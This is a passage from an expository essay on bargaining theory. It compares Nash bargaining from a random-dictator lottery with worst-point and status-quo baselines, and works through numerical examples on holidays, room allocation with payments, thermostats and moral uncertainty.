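De Clippel's theorem also assumes that utility is transferable at the margin, meaning that at any efficient deal that leaves nobody below the disagreement point, one party can give up a little utility to raise another's. A dictator would then take any excess over the others' disagreement payoffs, so there would be no spill-over.

It fits dividing money much better than choosing a building or a policy. Bob gets some value from Ann's library, but Ann can't turn his enjoyment into more of her own.

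De Clippel's example shows what can happen without the assumption. Let the feasible set be the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0), and let the disagreement point be (0, 0). The first party's favourite is (2, 0) and the second party's is (1, 1), so an even lottery between them gives (1.5, 0.5). On the edge between the two favourites, the payoffs add up to 2, and their product is largest at (1, 1). The Nash solution therefore gives the first party 1, half of its greatest possible gain, whereas the lottery would give it 1.5.

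This outcome passes the test under Rachmilevitch's two-party definition because he counts only half the distance from a party's disagreement payoff to its best payoff and ignores what it gets from the other party's turn. If we move the disagreement point to (1.5, 0.5), the first party keeps its 1.5, because that point is already efficient and the Nash solution stays there.

A case with three parties shows how the choice of method affects each of them. Dana, Eli and Fay are planning a holiday together. Eli's favourite is the lake, but he half likes Dana's favourite, the beach:

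| | Dana | Eli | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lake | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mountains | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Take the Nash solution from the worst point, (0, 0, 0), with equal weights. If b, l and m are the probabilities of the beach, the lake and the mountains, we need to maximise

b × (0.5b + l) × m, where b + l + m = 1

For any fixed ratio of b to l, the first two factors together are proportional to (1 − m)². The whole product is therefore proportional to (1 − m)² × m, which is largest at m = 1/3. That leaves l = 2/3 − b, and Dana's and Eli's payoffs multiply to b × (2/3 − 0.5b). This keeps rising until b reaches 2/3, so the lake gets no chance at all. The expected payoffs are

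- Dana: 2/3
- Eli: 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3
- Fay: 1/3

Everyone gets at least a third, as the inequality requires. But in a random-dictator lottery with equal chances, the expected payoffs would be

- Dana: (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3
- Eli: (0.5 + 1 + 0)/3 = 1/2
- Fay: (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/3

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from the worst point gives each of them 0.4, which is still less than the ½ Eli gets from the lottery.

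The lottery is already efficient here. Half of Dana's payoff plus all of Eli's and Fay's adds up to 1 at each destination, so it does in every lottery among them too. A deal that made someone better off and no one worse off would need a higher total. When the random-dictator lottery is the disagreement point, the three therefore have no further gains to share, and the compromise is the lottery itself.

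Eli can object that he would rather draw lots than accept the Nash solution from the worst point. Dana can reply that he has no more right to control the holiday than she has, and that he is better off under the lottery only because his tastes overlap with hers. She can add that the Nash solution from the worst point gives everyone their third and has a higher total on these scales, 4/3 instead of 7/6. Eli's objection has force only if drawing lots is an appropriate fallback.

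In other cases, the spill-over rules out deals that look unfair. Gul and Pesendorfer (2020), in *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, count an outcome as equitable if it would be the obvious equal division in some more generous but simpler bargaining problem. With two parties, every efficient outcome that gives each party at least half of its greatest possible gain is equitable. Giving each of three parties at least a third of its greatest possible gain is not enough to make an efficient outcome equitable. In their example, the efficient options give payoffs of (1, 1, ½) and (⅓, ⅓, 1), and disagreement gives everyone 0. Gul and Pesendorfer show that the second option is not equitable. The random-dictator point would exclude it too. The first two parties both prefer the first option, so the point is (7/9, 7/9, 2/3), and neither would accept ⅓.

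Other theorists have designed new solutions that guarantee the simpler minimum, without spill-over. Karos and Rachmilevitch (2018), in *The Midpoint-Constrained Egalitarian Bargaining Solution*, start from equal gains for all parties. Equal gains can leave a party with less than 1/n of its best payoff, so they select the feasible outcome closest to equal gains that meets this minimum. Karos and Rachmilevitch (2025), in *Axiomatic bargaining theory*, derive a related rule from five axioms that they regard as uncontroversial, including symmetry and midpoint domination. This rule gives each party 1/n of its best payoff and then divides the remainder equally.

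An equal division of what remains depends on the units of utility, as de Clippel pointed out. For the couple with a third outing worth 0.7 to each, the rule first gives each partner 0.5 and then another 0.2, so they choose the third outing. Doubling the second partner's utilities changes no preferences, but the rule then selects a lottery between the third outing and the park, worth about 0.74 to the first partner and, on the original scale, 0.62 to the second. A designer with no common unit for comparing the parties would have to choose one arbitrarily to use this rule.

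### Comparison with adding up utilities

Maximising total utility guarantees no minimum utility to any individual, so a party in the minority may get nothing. On the scales in the holiday table, the beach has a total of 1.5, while the lake and the mountains have 1 each, so this rule sends everyone to the beach and Fay gets nothing. The total is always at least as high as under the random-dictator lottery, since the lottery is one of the feasible choices.

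Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, defends a rule of this kind, called relative utilitarianism. It sets each party's utility to 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at its best outcome, and then maximises the sum. In support of the rule, Peitler considers an arbitrator who must give an indivisible item to one of two people. The Nash solution is to toss a coin. But if the arbitrator's own preferences follow expected utility theory, the value of the toss is the average of the values of the two allocations, so the arbitrator can't strictly prefer the toss to both.

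Peitler suggests that the coin appeals to us for reasons that should be left out of the theory. People may like to see that they had an equal chance, a coin is an obvious way to break a tie, and it prevents a biased arbitrator from helping a friend. To remove these reasons, he asks us to imagine an unbiased arbitrator who tosses the coin in secret. He also notes that the American Arbitration Association reports deciding clearly in favour of one party in over 94.5% of its cases.

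The person who would otherwise lose has a reason to want even a secret toss, because it gives them a half chance of the item instead of none. Relative utilitarianism only permits the toss, while a floor of ½ for each person requires it, since giving the item to either person outright leaves the other with 0. The floor is therefore incompatible with Peitler's standard for the arbitrator. The choice between them depends on whether fairness concerns each party's prospects before the draw or only the outcomes the arbitrator could select.

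Each party gets at least its lottery payoff because the bargaining solution excludes every deal that leaves someone below the disagreement point. Maximising the sum of normalised gains over the remaining deals, instead of the product, would preserve this floor, but it could leave one party with exactly its lottery payoff while others took all the additional gains. The Nash product prevents this when everyone can gain, because it gives each of n equally weighted parties at least 1/n of its greatest possible improvement on the lottery. With two parties, Rachmilevitch (2023) places the Nash solution on the stretch of the frontier between the deal with the largest sum and the deal with equal gains.

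## How does the compromise differ from one based on the status quo or the worst outcome?

With two parties, a graph of the Pareto frontier shows which way the compromise moves when the disagreement point changes.

### The slope rule

Suppose the frontier is a smooth curve, u₂ = f(u₁), which falls as the first party's payoff rises. Choosing a deal on it comes down to choosing u₁, and the product of gains is

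(u₁ − d₁) × (f(u₁) − d₂)

At the maximum, the derivative of this product is zero:

(f(u₁) − d₂) + (u₁ − d₁) × f′(u₁) = 0

Since f(u₁) is u₂, we can rearrange this to

(u₂ − d₂) / (u₁ − d₁) = −f′(u₁)

The left side is the slope of the line from the disagreement point to the deal. The right side is the frontier's *steepness* at the deal, which is its slope with the sign reversed. If the frontier falls by 2 for every step of 1 to the right, the line must rise by 2 over the same step. Unequal weights multiply the right side by w₂/w₁.

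Only one deal can satisfy this condition. The lecture notes *Bargaining* explain that if one deal has a higher product than another, every mixture of the two also has a higher product than the worse one. The product therefore can't have a second, lower peak where its derivative is also zero.

If the first party's disagreement payoff rises, the old deal is horizontally closer to the new disagreement point, so the line between them is steeper than the frontier at the old deal. Moving right along the frontier makes the frontier steeper and the line flatter until the two are equally steep again. The deal therefore moves in the first party's favour. Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, studied this property for bargaining solutions in general.

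Raising both parties' disagreement payoffs can leave the deal unchanged. Every point on the line between the disagreement point and the Nash solution leads to the same solution, because the line from that point to the solution has the same slope. The effect on the deal depends on how much one party's disagreement payoff rises compared with the other's.

A frontier made from a few options and lotteries between them has straight edges and corners. A corner is the Nash solution if the slope of the line from the disagreement point to that corner is anywhere between the steepness of the two edges that meet there. Small changes in the disagreement point may then leave the solution unchanged.

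### One compromise option and three disagreement points

Let the first party's favourite be worth (1, 0) and the second party's (0, 1). There is also a compromise option, C, worth (0.9, 0.6), and the parties can use lotteries. The frontier has two edges:

- From (0, 1) to C, the steepness is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.
- From C to (1, 0), the steepness is 0.6/0.1, or 6.

C is therefore the Nash solution whenever the line to it from the disagreement point has a slope between 0.44 and 6. Suppose that doing nothing is worth (0.2, 0.6). With equal weights and equal chances in the lottery, the results are:

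| Disagreement point | Gains from C | Slope of the line to C | Nash solution | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst point (0, 0) | 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.67 | (0.90, 0.60) | 100% |
| Random-dictator point (0.5, 0.5) | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.25 | (0.81, 0.64) | 90% |
| Status quo (0.2, 0.6) | 0.7 and 0 | 0 | (0.55, 0.76) | 61% |

The worst point here is the same whether we take it over all outcomes or only the frontier. No option gives both parties 0, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the worst point need not be feasible.

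From the other two disagreement points, the line to C is too flat, so the solution lies on the edge between C and the second party's favourite. On that edge, u₂ = 1 − (4/9)u₁. For the random-dictator point, the slope rule requires

(1 − (4/9)u₁ − 0.5) / (u₁ − 0.5) = 4/9

which gives u₁ = 0.8125 and u₂ ≈ 0.639. For the status quo, it requires

(1 − (4/9)u₁ − 0.6) / (u₁ − 0.2) = 4/9

which gives u₁ = 0.55 and u₂ ≈ 0.756.

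Shifting one percentage point of probability from C to the second party's favourite lowers the first party's utility by 0.009 and raises the second's by 0.004, whatever the disagreement point is. The Nash product rises if the second party's gain over the disagreement point grows by a larger percentage than the first party's shrinks. Measured from the worst point, the first party's gain shrinks by 1% and the second's grows by only 0.67%, so the parties should stay at C. Measured from the lottery, the first party's gain shrinks by 2.25% and the second's grows by 4%, so the shift raises the product and the deal moves away from C.

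Both parties could expect 0.5 from the lottery. C gives the second party hardly more than that, but it gives the first party much more. Using the lottery as the disagreement point takes the same amount off both gains, which matters more to the party with the smaller gain.

The status quo has a stronger effect because it already gives the second party 0.6, exactly what C would give it. C therefore has a product of zero, and the first party, which has only 0.2 without a deal, must offer the second a substantial chance of its favourite. Reversing the status quo payoffs, to (0.6, 0.2), would not produce a matching shift towards the first party. The line from the status quo to C would have a slope of 1.33, so C would remain the solution. Moving from C towards the first party's favourite, the second party loses 0.6 for every 0.1 the first gains, and the first party's stronger position is not enough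 to justify that.

These shifts occur only if the parties can choose lotteries. If they had to choose a single option, they would choose C under all three baselines, because each party's favourite either leaves the other below its disagreement payoff or, with the worst point, gives a Nash product of zero. With lotteries, using the random-dictator point as the baseline also makes the result less certain. The first party has an almost 10% chance of getting nothing, whereas with the worst point it is sure to get 0.9.

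### When does the lottery help the party that is doing less well?

The lottery baseline has a similar effect for any two parties with equal chances and equal weights, when compared with a baseline that gives each party its lowest utility on the Pareto frontier. The frontier runs from one party's favourite outcome to the other's. If we scale each party's utility to run from 0 to 1 along the frontier, each party gets 0 from the other's favourite and expects ½ from the lottery.

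Suppose the Nash solution from the worst point is (s₁, s₂), with s₁ the larger. Both are at least ½, as the previous section showed. The line from (0, 0) to this deal has slope s₂/s₁, and the line from (½, ½) has slope

(s₂ − ½) / (s₁ − ½)

This is smaller, because subtracting ½ removes a larger fraction of the smaller number. The slope rule then implies that the deal moves towards the second party or stays at a corner. Switching from the frontier's worst point to the lottery therefore never hurts the party that was getting the smaller fraction of its range.

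Unequal chances can reverse this. If the first party has an 85% chance of being dictator, the random-dictator point is (0.85, 0.15) and the line from there to C has a slope of 9. Even with equal weights in the Nash product, the solution moves towards the first party's favourite, to (0.9125, 0.525).

In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version, a higher credence in a moral theory helps it twice if the random-dictator point is the baseline, through its chance in the lottery and its weight in the Nash product, but only once if the worst point is. This makes the compromise more sensitive to credences:

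| Compromise option | Chosen from the worst point if the first theory's credence is | Chosen from the random-dictator point if it is |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.6) | 0.40 to 0.90 | about 0.54 to 0.74 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.30 to 0.70 | about 0.44 to 0.56 |

The second row is the triangle from the couple's outing. Outside the range, the deal may change only slightly. With a credence of 0.6 in the first theory, the random-dictator point leads to about (0.74, 0.61) instead of (0.7, 0.7).

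If the two favourites are the only options, the frontier is a straight line. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that, in this case, the Nash solution with the worst point as the disagreement point is the random-dictator lottery. Without C, the worst-point and random-dictator baselines would both give (0.5, 0.5), while the status quo of (0.2, 0.6) would give (0.3, 0.7).

At the other extreme, an option that is almost ideal for both parties makes the baseline unimportant. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a budget either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism cares much more about the budget and common-sense morality about not killing:

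| | Utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

The second option gives each theory what it cares about most. The frontier's edges meet there with steepnesses of 1/19 and 19, and the Nash bargain selects this option whenever the line to it from the disagreement point has a slope between those values. Nearly any line from below and to the left does. The random-dictator point (0, 0) and the point that combines each theory's worst payoff on the frontier (−10, −10) therefore both lead to the second option. Even a status quo worth −10 to utilitarianism and 7 to common-sense morality would give the same result.

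### A worst outcome that reverses the decision

The difference between baselines can be much larger when the worst outcome is a catastrophe that no party favours. Derek Shiller, who developed the Moral Parliament Tool with Arvo Muñoz Morán at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, gives an example. The tool shows how someone unsure between several moral worldviews might divide a budget among projects.

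*Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, 2025) considers how artificial general intelligence could serve everyone's values. In the discussion that followed, John suggested Nash bargaining, and Shiller replied that its results had proved very sensitive to the choice of default (*All of Derek Shiller's Comments + Replies*).

Shiller's illustration has two worldviews. One cares about suffering everywhere, in proportion to its amount. The other cares about local matters and gives little weight to immense suffering elsewhere. They must choose between options A and B:

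| | Gains over the status quo | Product | Gains over the worst outcome | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 2 and 10 | 20 | 10,002 and 12 | 120,024 |
| Option B | 4 and 6 | 24 | 10,004 and 8 | 80,032 |

Option B wins if gains are measured from the status quo, and option A wins if they are measured from the worst outcome. Relative to the status quo, choosing B instead of A doubles the first worldview's gain and reduces the second's by 40%. The worst outcome is 10,000 units below the status quo for the first worldview but only 2 units below it for the second. When gains are measured from there, the same choice increases the first worldview's gain by 0.02% and reduces the second's by a third.

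The worldview that regards the catastrophe as terrible is therefore in the weaker bargaining position, although neither worldview favors the catastrophe. The rat experiments caused the same problem for Abdullah, but here the disaster is so large that one party has almost no influence. If the worst outcome were a million units below the status quo instead of 10,000, the first worldview's preference between A and B would count for even less.

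As in Abdullah's case, the random-dictator point and the worst point over the frontier both avoid this problem. Suppose A and B are the only efficient options. The first worldview would choose B and the second would choose A, so an equal-chance lottery between them is worth (3, 8), measured from the status quo. No other deal would be better for both worldviews, so the lottery is the compromise. Using the worst point over the frontier, (2, 6), as the disagreement point also leads to (3, 8).

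Shiller also objected that anyone who is happy with the default gets disproportionate bargaining power. If the default is no future at all, it is hard to find any bargain with anti-natalists, who think it wrong to bring new people into existence. If the default is the status quo, someone who likes it can oppose any deal that departs far from it. The lottery gives a similar advantage to a party that likes the other parties' favourites, as Cal did in the choice about the building.

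Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* says that the Moral Parliament Tool uses the split budget described earlier as its default. The supplement also mentions following the worldview with the highest credence if talks fail, so that worldviews that would do badly have a strong reason to cooperate. But the favoured worldview would have no such reason. If the first party in the C example is certain to be dictator, the disagreement point is (1, 0), and the only deal it would accept is its own favourite. A lottery gives both parties a reason to compromise because either might lose control.

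### When the parties can pay each other

Payments let one party have its favourite option and compensate the others. *A New Approach to Fair Distribution of Welfare* (Babaioff and Feige, 2019) studies groups that choose one option together and can make payments that add up to zero. In its main example, students renting an apartment must decide who gets which bedroom. Each student values the rooms in money, and a student's utility is the value of their room plus any payment received or minus any payment made.

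Babaioff and Feige use random priority as the students' fallback. The students choose in random order, and each takes the best room left but can't also demand money.

If the parties can pay each other, the most valuable option gives them the largest total to share. Each extra unit of money for one party means one less for another, so with two parties the frontier is a straight line with a slope of −1. By the slope rule, the line from the disagreement point to the Nash solution must then have a slope of 1, so both parties gain the same amount of money over the disagreement point. Babaioff and Feige obtain the same result for any number of parties.

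In a two-agent example, the first option is worth 24 to the first agent and 0 to the second, and the second option is worth 0 to the first agent and 4 to the second. Random priority gives the agents expected payoffs of 12 and 2, for a total of 14. The first option has the higher total value, 24, and the Nash solution splits the extra 10 equally, so the agents get 17 and 7. They choose the first option, and the first agent pays the second 7.

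Babaioff and Feige object that the second agent ends up with 7 when its best option is worth only 4. They think an agent should be able to justify a payment to those who pay it. The second agent can reasonably ask for compensation because the group did not choose its favourite, but it loses only 4 from that.

Using the worst outcome as the disagreement point would produce an even larger payment. If both agents' disagreement payoffs were 0, the Nash solution would give each of them 12. The first agent would get the same as in the lottery, and the second would get three times the value of its best option. Switching to the random-dictator point raises the first agent's disagreement payoff by 12 and the second's by only 2, so the deal shifts 5 units from the second agent to the first.

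Babaioff and Feige therefore set an upper limit on what any party or group of parties may receive. For a group S, the limit is the largest total value that a single option could give its members:

W_max(S) = the maximum, over all options, of the sum of the members' values

A single party may not receive more than its best option is worth to it. Without payments, this limit would never matter, because no lottery over options can be worth more to a party than its favourite option. The limits on larger groups require a common unit of value, which money provides here but moral theories may lack.

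Their solution makes the gains over the lottery as equal as the limits allow. It first makes the smallest gain as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. When an extra condition holds, which it always does for two agents and for room allocation, a procedure called *water filling* finds the solution:

1. Start with each party's expected payoff from the lottery.
2. Raise all the payoffs at the same rate until some party or group reaches its limit.
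3. Hold those parties' payoffs fixed and continue to raise the others.
4. Stop when every party has reached a limit, alone or in a group.

In the two-agent example, the payoffs rise from 12 and 2 to 14 and 4, where the second agent reaches its limit. The first agent then gets the remaining 6, so the final payoffs are 20 and 4.

| Method | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random priority without payments | 12 | 2 |
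| Nash solution from the worst point | 12 | 12 |
| Nash solution from random priority | 17 | 7 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from random priority | 20.6 | 3.4 |
| Shapley value | 22 | 2 |
| Babaioff and Feige's solution | 20 | 4 |

For the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, Babaioff and Feige measure each party's greatest possible gain by its best option without payments. The Shapley value gives each party its average contribution to the group's largest possible total when the parties join in random order. This calculation ignores the lottery, and here it gives the second agent no more than the lottery does, which Babaioff and Feige consider unfair.

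The limits on groups prevent payments between people who have no conflict with each other. Suppose four people share a house. The first two care only about rooms 1 and 2, and the other two care only about rooms 3 and 4:

| | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Person 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 20 |

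Random priority gives the four people 6, 8, 6 and 12, for a total of 32. Giving each person the room with their own number raises the total to 40. The Nash solution divides the extra 8 equally, so they get 8, 10, 8 and 14. The first two then have 18 in total, although their rooms can be worth at most 16 to them. The other two have paid them the remaining 2 for no apparent reason, and there would be no such payment if the pairs lived in separate houses. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also requires a payment between the pairs, but only of 1.

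Water filling raises all four payoffs by 1, which brings the first pair to its combined limit of 16. Person 3 reaches a limit of 8 after a further rise of 1, and person 4 receives the rest of the second pair's total of 24. The final payoffs are 7, 9, 8 and 16, and each pair has divided only its own gains.

With three or more parties, the upper limits can conflict with the guarantee that nobody does worse than the disagreement point. Babaioff and Feige give an example with three agents and two options. The first option is worth 0 to every agent and is what happens if they disagree. The second is worth −1 to the first agent and 1 to each of the others, for a total of 1. The first and second agents together can get at most 0, and so can the first and third. Since nobody may get less than 0, all three must get exactly 0, and the agents cannot distribute the total of 1.

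Using the random-dictator point instead does not resolve the conflict. Two of the three agents would choose the second option as dictator, so the lottery is worth −2/3 to the first agent and 2/3 to each of the others. To distribute the whole total within the limits, the second and third agents must each receive 1, which leaves the first with −1, less than the −2/3 it would expect from the lottery.

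Babaioff and Feige prove that such conflicts can't occur if adding an agent to a group never raises W_max by more than adding that agent to part of the group. Room allocation meets this condition. The three-agent example doesn't, because adding the third agent to the first leaves W_max unchanged, while adding it to the first and second raises W_max by 1.

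## What happens when people's ideals lie along a spectrum?

Many disagreements are about a position on a scale, such as how high to set a tax or a thermostat. Suppose each outcome is a position x on a line and person i's ideal position is tᵢ. The person's loss from any other position is the square of its distance from the ideal:

lossᵢ(x) = (x − tᵢ)²

A person's utility is the negative of their loss. Because the loss is the square of the distance from their ideal, people hardly mind a small departure, but they mind each further step more than the last. Under these assumptions, the Nash solution with the random-dictator lottery as the disagreement point is the mean of the ideals.

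Political scientists have long used ideal points to describe voters and legislators, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that some work on aligning AI with many people's preferences now does the same. In *PAL*, Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) give each user of an AI model an ideal point in a learned space of possible outputs, then use two outputs' squared distances from that point to predict which one the user will prefer.

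### Why the mean is the Nash solution

Let pⱼ be the probability that the lottery selects person j. The mean of the ideals is m = Σⱼ pⱼ tⱼ, and their variance, which measures how spread out they are, is V = Σⱼ pⱼ (tⱼ − m)².

If the lottery selects person j, the outcome is tⱼ and person i loses (tⱼ − tᵢ)². We can split the distance between the two ideals at the mean:

tⱼ − tᵢ = (tⱼ − m) + (m − tᵢ)

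Squaring this and averaging over the possible draws gives

Σⱼ pⱼ (tⱼ − tᵢ)² = V + 2(m − tᵢ) × Σⱼ pⱼ (tⱼ − m) + (m − tᵢ)²

The middle term is zero, because deviations from a mean average out to zero. Person i's expected loss from the lottery is therefore

V + (m − tᵢ)²

The second part is what person i would lose if the group chose the mean. Choosing the mean instead of holding the lottery therefore reduces everyone's loss by exactly V, however far their ideal is from the mean. The lottery's average position is already m, so choosing the mean removes only the uncertainty.

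It remains to show that no other deal has a larger product of gains. At position x, person i's gain over the lottery is

gᵢ(x) = V + (m − tᵢ)² − (x − tᵢ)²

Now average these gains over all the people, using the lottery's probabilities. The average of (m − tᵢ)² is V by definition. Splitting x − tᵢ at the mean shows that the average of (x − tᵢ)² is V + (x − m)². So

Σᵢ pᵢ gᵢ(x) = V − (x − m)²

The average gain is at most V, and it equals V only at the mean, m. If the exponents in the Nash product are the same probabilities, the product is a geometric mean of the gains, so it can't exceed their ordinary average. At x = m every gain equals V, so the product also equals V, its maximum. A lottery over positions can't give a higher product, because its average gain is V minus its expected squared distance from m.

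Feldman and Wilf (2011), in *Strategyproof Location on a Network and the mini-Sum-of-Squares Objective*, proved a closely related result about where to put a facility such as a library or fire station. The total squared distance to people's locations is smallest at their mean, and choosing a random person's location gives exactly twice that minimum in expectation, wherever the people are. The formulas above give the same ratio, since the average loss is 2V under the lottery and V at the mean. In Feldman and Wilf's model, however, squared distance measures the group's loss, while each person's own loss is the plain distance.

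Elections can resemble a random-dictator lottery. In *An Overlapping Generations Model of Electoral Competition*, Alesina and Spear (1987) consider two parties with different ideal policies on a line. Presidents serve a single term, so they have no reason to keep a promise to be moderate, and voters know this. The winner enacts their own party's ideal, and because the election result is uncertain, policy is in effect a lottery between the two ideals. Each further step away from a party's ideal bothers it more than the last, so if the parties care only about policy, both would do better to agree in advance on one policy that whoever wins will enact.

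Alesina and Spear leave the choice of that policy to bargaining. If the losses are squared and the weights equal the chances of winning, the Nash solution is the mean. If the parties' ideals are 0 and 1, and the party at 0 has a 60% chance of winning, the agreed policy would be 0.4. The agreement would have to bind the winner, who would still prefer their own ideal after the election.

### Weights, dimensions and units

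The proof allows unequal lottery probabilities, but only if the exponents in the Nash product match them. If two people with ideals at 0 and 1 have equal chances in the lottery but exponents of 0.25 and 0.75, respectively, the solution is about 0.59, between the lottery's mean of 0.5 and the exponent-weighted mean of 0.75. The first person would refuse anything above 0.71, because their squared loss would exceed the 0.5 they expect from the lottery.

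The result also holds in several dimensions if everyone's loss is the ordinary squared distance. This is the sum of the squared differences along each dimension, so the same steps work for each one. The solution is the mean position in every dimension, and each person gains the sum of the variances.

The mean is still the solution if person i's losses are multiplied by a constant kᵢ, because this multiplies their gain over the lottery by kᵢ at every position.

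Adding up utilities gives a different answer. The position with the smallest total loss is

x = Σᵢ kᵢtᵢ / Σᵢ kᵢ

With ideals at 0, 0 and 1 and equal constants, the point that maximizes total utility is 1/3, the ordinary mean. If we multiply the third person's losses by ten, it moves to 10/12, or about 0.83. Someone who adds up utilities must decide whether the third person really cares ten times as much. The Nash solution is the same either way, so it doesn't require that judgment, but it also gives the third person no extra weight if they really do care more.

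*Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) argues that any theory of compromise must compare utilities between people. In its example, the Roman consuls Caesar and Bibulus dispute a policy between 0 and 1, which Caesar wants low and Bibulus wants high. We can't weigh one consul's gain against the other's loss if we know only how each ranks the policies. Echenique and Núñez therefore construct a common scale, on which a policy's value to a consul is the fraction of all policies that he likes no better than that one. They choose the policy 0.5, which makes the lower of the two consuls' values as high as possible.

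The Nash solution also takes account of the consuls' preferences among lotteries, which a ranking of policies leaves out. Echenique and Núñez illustrate the difficulty of comparison with a utility of 1 − x for Caesar and √x for Bibulus. If we take these curves to describe the consuls' attitudes to risk, each expects 0.5 from an even random-dictator lottery, and the product of gains is

(0.5 − x) × (√x − 0.5)

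It is largest at about 0.37, which is closer to Caesar's ideal. Bibulus is averse to risk and Caesar is not, so Bibulus gives up more to avoid the draw. Echenique and Núñez's compromise is unaffected by this difference, but it depends on how we measure the set of policies. Counting some stretches of the line more heavily than others would change the fractions.

### Two people at one end and one at the other

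Suppose three people share an office. Two want the thermostat at position 0 and the third wants it at 1. With equal chances and equal weights, the mean of their ideals is 1/3 and the variance is 2/9. Under the lottery, each person at 0 has an expected loss of 1/3 and the person at 1 has an expected loss of 2/3. Setting the thermostat at the mean reduces these losses to 1/9 and 4/9, so everyone gains 2/9.

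The Pareto frontier consists of the positions from 0 to 1, and the largest loss on it is 1 for each person. Measured from this worst point, the product of gains is

(1 − x²)² × (1 − (1 − x)²)

With the worst point as the baseline, setting the derivative of the Nash product to zero gives 3x³ − 5x² − x + 1 = 0, which has one solution between 0 and 1, at about 0.40. If position 0 is 18°C and position 1 is 21°C, the lottery baseline sets the thermostat to 19°C, and the worst-point baseline sets it to about 19.2°C.

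The worst point over all outcomes again depends on options that nobody wants. If the thermostat ran from −10 to 10, the product would be largest at about 0.29.

If the disagreement point is to leave the thermostat at its current setting, and that setting is somewhere between 0 and 1, bargaining can't move it, because turning it up harms the two people who want 0 and turning it down harms the person who wants 1. Lotteries don't help, because people with squared losses always prefer a lottery's average setting to the lottery itself. A thermostat at 0.9 would stay there, even though two of the three people want 0.

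A status quo beyond both ideals leaves room for a deal, but it also affects who benefits. If the thermostat is at 2, everyone wants it lower, especially the people whose ideal is 0. The Nash solution is 2/3, which favours the person whose ideal is 1.

| Disagreement point | Nash solution | Loss of each person at 0 | Loss of the person at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-dictator point | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
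| Worst point over the frontier | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Status quo of 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Status quo of 2 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

The worst point is more generous than the lottery to the person who is outnumbered. The gap grows, relative to the size of the minority, as the minority gets smaller:

| Share of people at 1 | Solution from the random-dictator point | Solution from the frontier's worst point |
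|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.07 |

A majority of 99% expects to lose only 0.01 from the lottery, so it would refuse any position above 0.1. If gains are instead measured from the worst point, each member of the majority has a gain of nearly 1 at any position close to their ideal. Moving the position from 0 to 0.07 increases each member's loss by less than 0.005, because squared loss is almost flat near the ideal, and raises the minority's gain from 0 to about 0.14.

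If the lottery is the disagreement point, moving a person's ideal by some distance moves the compromise by that distance times the person's probability of being drawn. This gives people a reason to exaggerate their ideals.

### When people care about different dimensions

The mean is no longer the best compromise if people disagree about which dimension matters more. Suppose two housemates must set the temperature, x, and how late music may play, y. The first wants both at 0 and cares four times as much about the temperature. The second wants both at 1 and cares four times as much about the music. Their losses are

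- First housemate: 4x² + y²
- Second housemate: (1 − x)² + 4(1 − y)²

Each would lose 5 at the other's ideal, so an even lottery costs each of them 2.5. At the mean, (0.5, 0.5), each loses 1.25. The sum of their losses is smallest when

- 4x = 1 − x, so x = 0.2
- y = 4(1 − y), so y = 0.8

The Nash solution is (0.2, 0.8), where each housemate loses 0.8. Their combined loss can't be less than 1.6, so their combined gain over the lottery can't be more than 5 − 1.6 = 3.4. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, and here each housemate gains exactly 1.7.

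Compared with the mean, the Nash bargain gives each housemate less of what they want on the issue they care less about and more on the other. They would not make this trade if they settled the temperature and the music separately, since each negotiation would end at 0.5.

For any number of people, the solution in each dimension is a weighted mean of the ideals. A person's weight in that mean is

wᵢ × kᵢ / gᵢ

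where wᵢ is their exponent in the Nash product, kᵢ is how much they care about the dimension and gᵢ is their total gain over the lottery. The housemates have equal exponents and equal gains, so the first one's ideal counts four times as much as the second's for the temperature, and the reverse is true for the music. In less symmetrical cases, the gains depend on the solution, so one has to solve for all the dimensions together.

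The solution depends only on the ratio between each person's own importance weights. If the first housemate had weights of 40 and 10 instead of 4 and 1, the solution would still be (0.2, 0.8), but the point with the smallest total loss would move to about (0.02, 0.29). If both housemates cared four times as much about the temperature as about the other issue, they would have nothing to trade and the solution would return to the mean.

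### When losses are not squared

The gain from replacing the lottery with the mean depends on how people's losses grow with distance from their ideals. Suppose each person's loss equals the distance from their ideal to the outcome, and everyone's ideal is at 0 or 1. If a fraction q of the people are at 1, the lottery gives each person at 0 an expected loss of q and each person at 1 an expected loss of 1 − q. A fixed position x gives them losses of x and 1 − x. The two losses add up to 1 in both cases, so no fixed position is better than the lottery for both groups. The mean, x = q, gives everyone the same expected loss as the lottery.

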